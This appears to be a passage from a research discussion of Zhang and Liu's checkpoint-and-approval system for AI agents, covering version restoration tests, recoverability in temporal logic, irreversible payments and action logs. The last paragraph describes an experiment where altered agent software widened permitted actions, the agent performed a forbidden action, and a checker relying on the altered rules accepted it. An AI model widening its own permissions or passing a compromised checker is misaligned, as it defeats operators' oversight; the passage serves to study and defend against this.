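One example is a document with an approved version A and a later version B that failed a check. In 20 tests with documents written by a language model, a system that always restores the newest copy picked B every time, whereas a system that followed the approval records picked A. Both systems restored their chosen file exactly, and both ended up with a valid document because the model repaired the fault in B. Checking only the final document would have missed the wrong choice in all 20 cases.

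Another test varied the circumstances at the moment of failure. In some cases the system had to continue, and in others it had to stop because the approval had expired or an earlier action might already have had an outside effect. It decided correctly in all 36 runs. Zhang and Liu supplied the rules and built the cases themselves, so these scores show that the software follows its rules, not that it can discover good ones.

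This kind of recoverability neither implies AG EF safe nor follows from it. A rover at (4,2) that recognises its position and stops has made a correct decision by Zhang and Liu's standard, but can't get home. Conversely, a system may always have a way back to safety and still restore B.

Their definition also concerns a different part of the state. Write the full state as (d, w), where d is everything a checkpoint saves and w is the rest of the world. Restoring checkpoint A changes (d, w) to (d_A, w). If "safe" depends only on d, and a good checkpoint always remains readable, then EF safe is true everywhere, because restoring is always a possible step. If "safe" depends on w, restoring a checkpoint doesn't help the agent reach a safe state, because w stays the same.

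If an agent pays the wrong person, restoring its files doesn't return the money. EF refunded may still be true, because the recipient could send the money back, but ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F refunded is false if the recipient can refuse. If the restored files date from before the payment, the agent has no record of it and may pay again. Zhang and Liu guard against part of this problem by keeping a log of attempted actions outside the saved state, so that a restore can't erase it. They also let the system refuse to retry when it is uncertain whether an earlier action took effect.

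In their last experiment, they replaced part of the agent's software with a version that widened the list of permitted actions, and the system carried out an action that the original rules forbade. The checker accepted the run when it took its copy of the rules from the altered software, but rejected it when it used a copy that the operator had kept separately. Because the checker works from a log, it could reject the run only after the action had taken effect. If nothing can reverse an action, the software has to check the request before carrying it out, as the shield did for the rover at (3,3).
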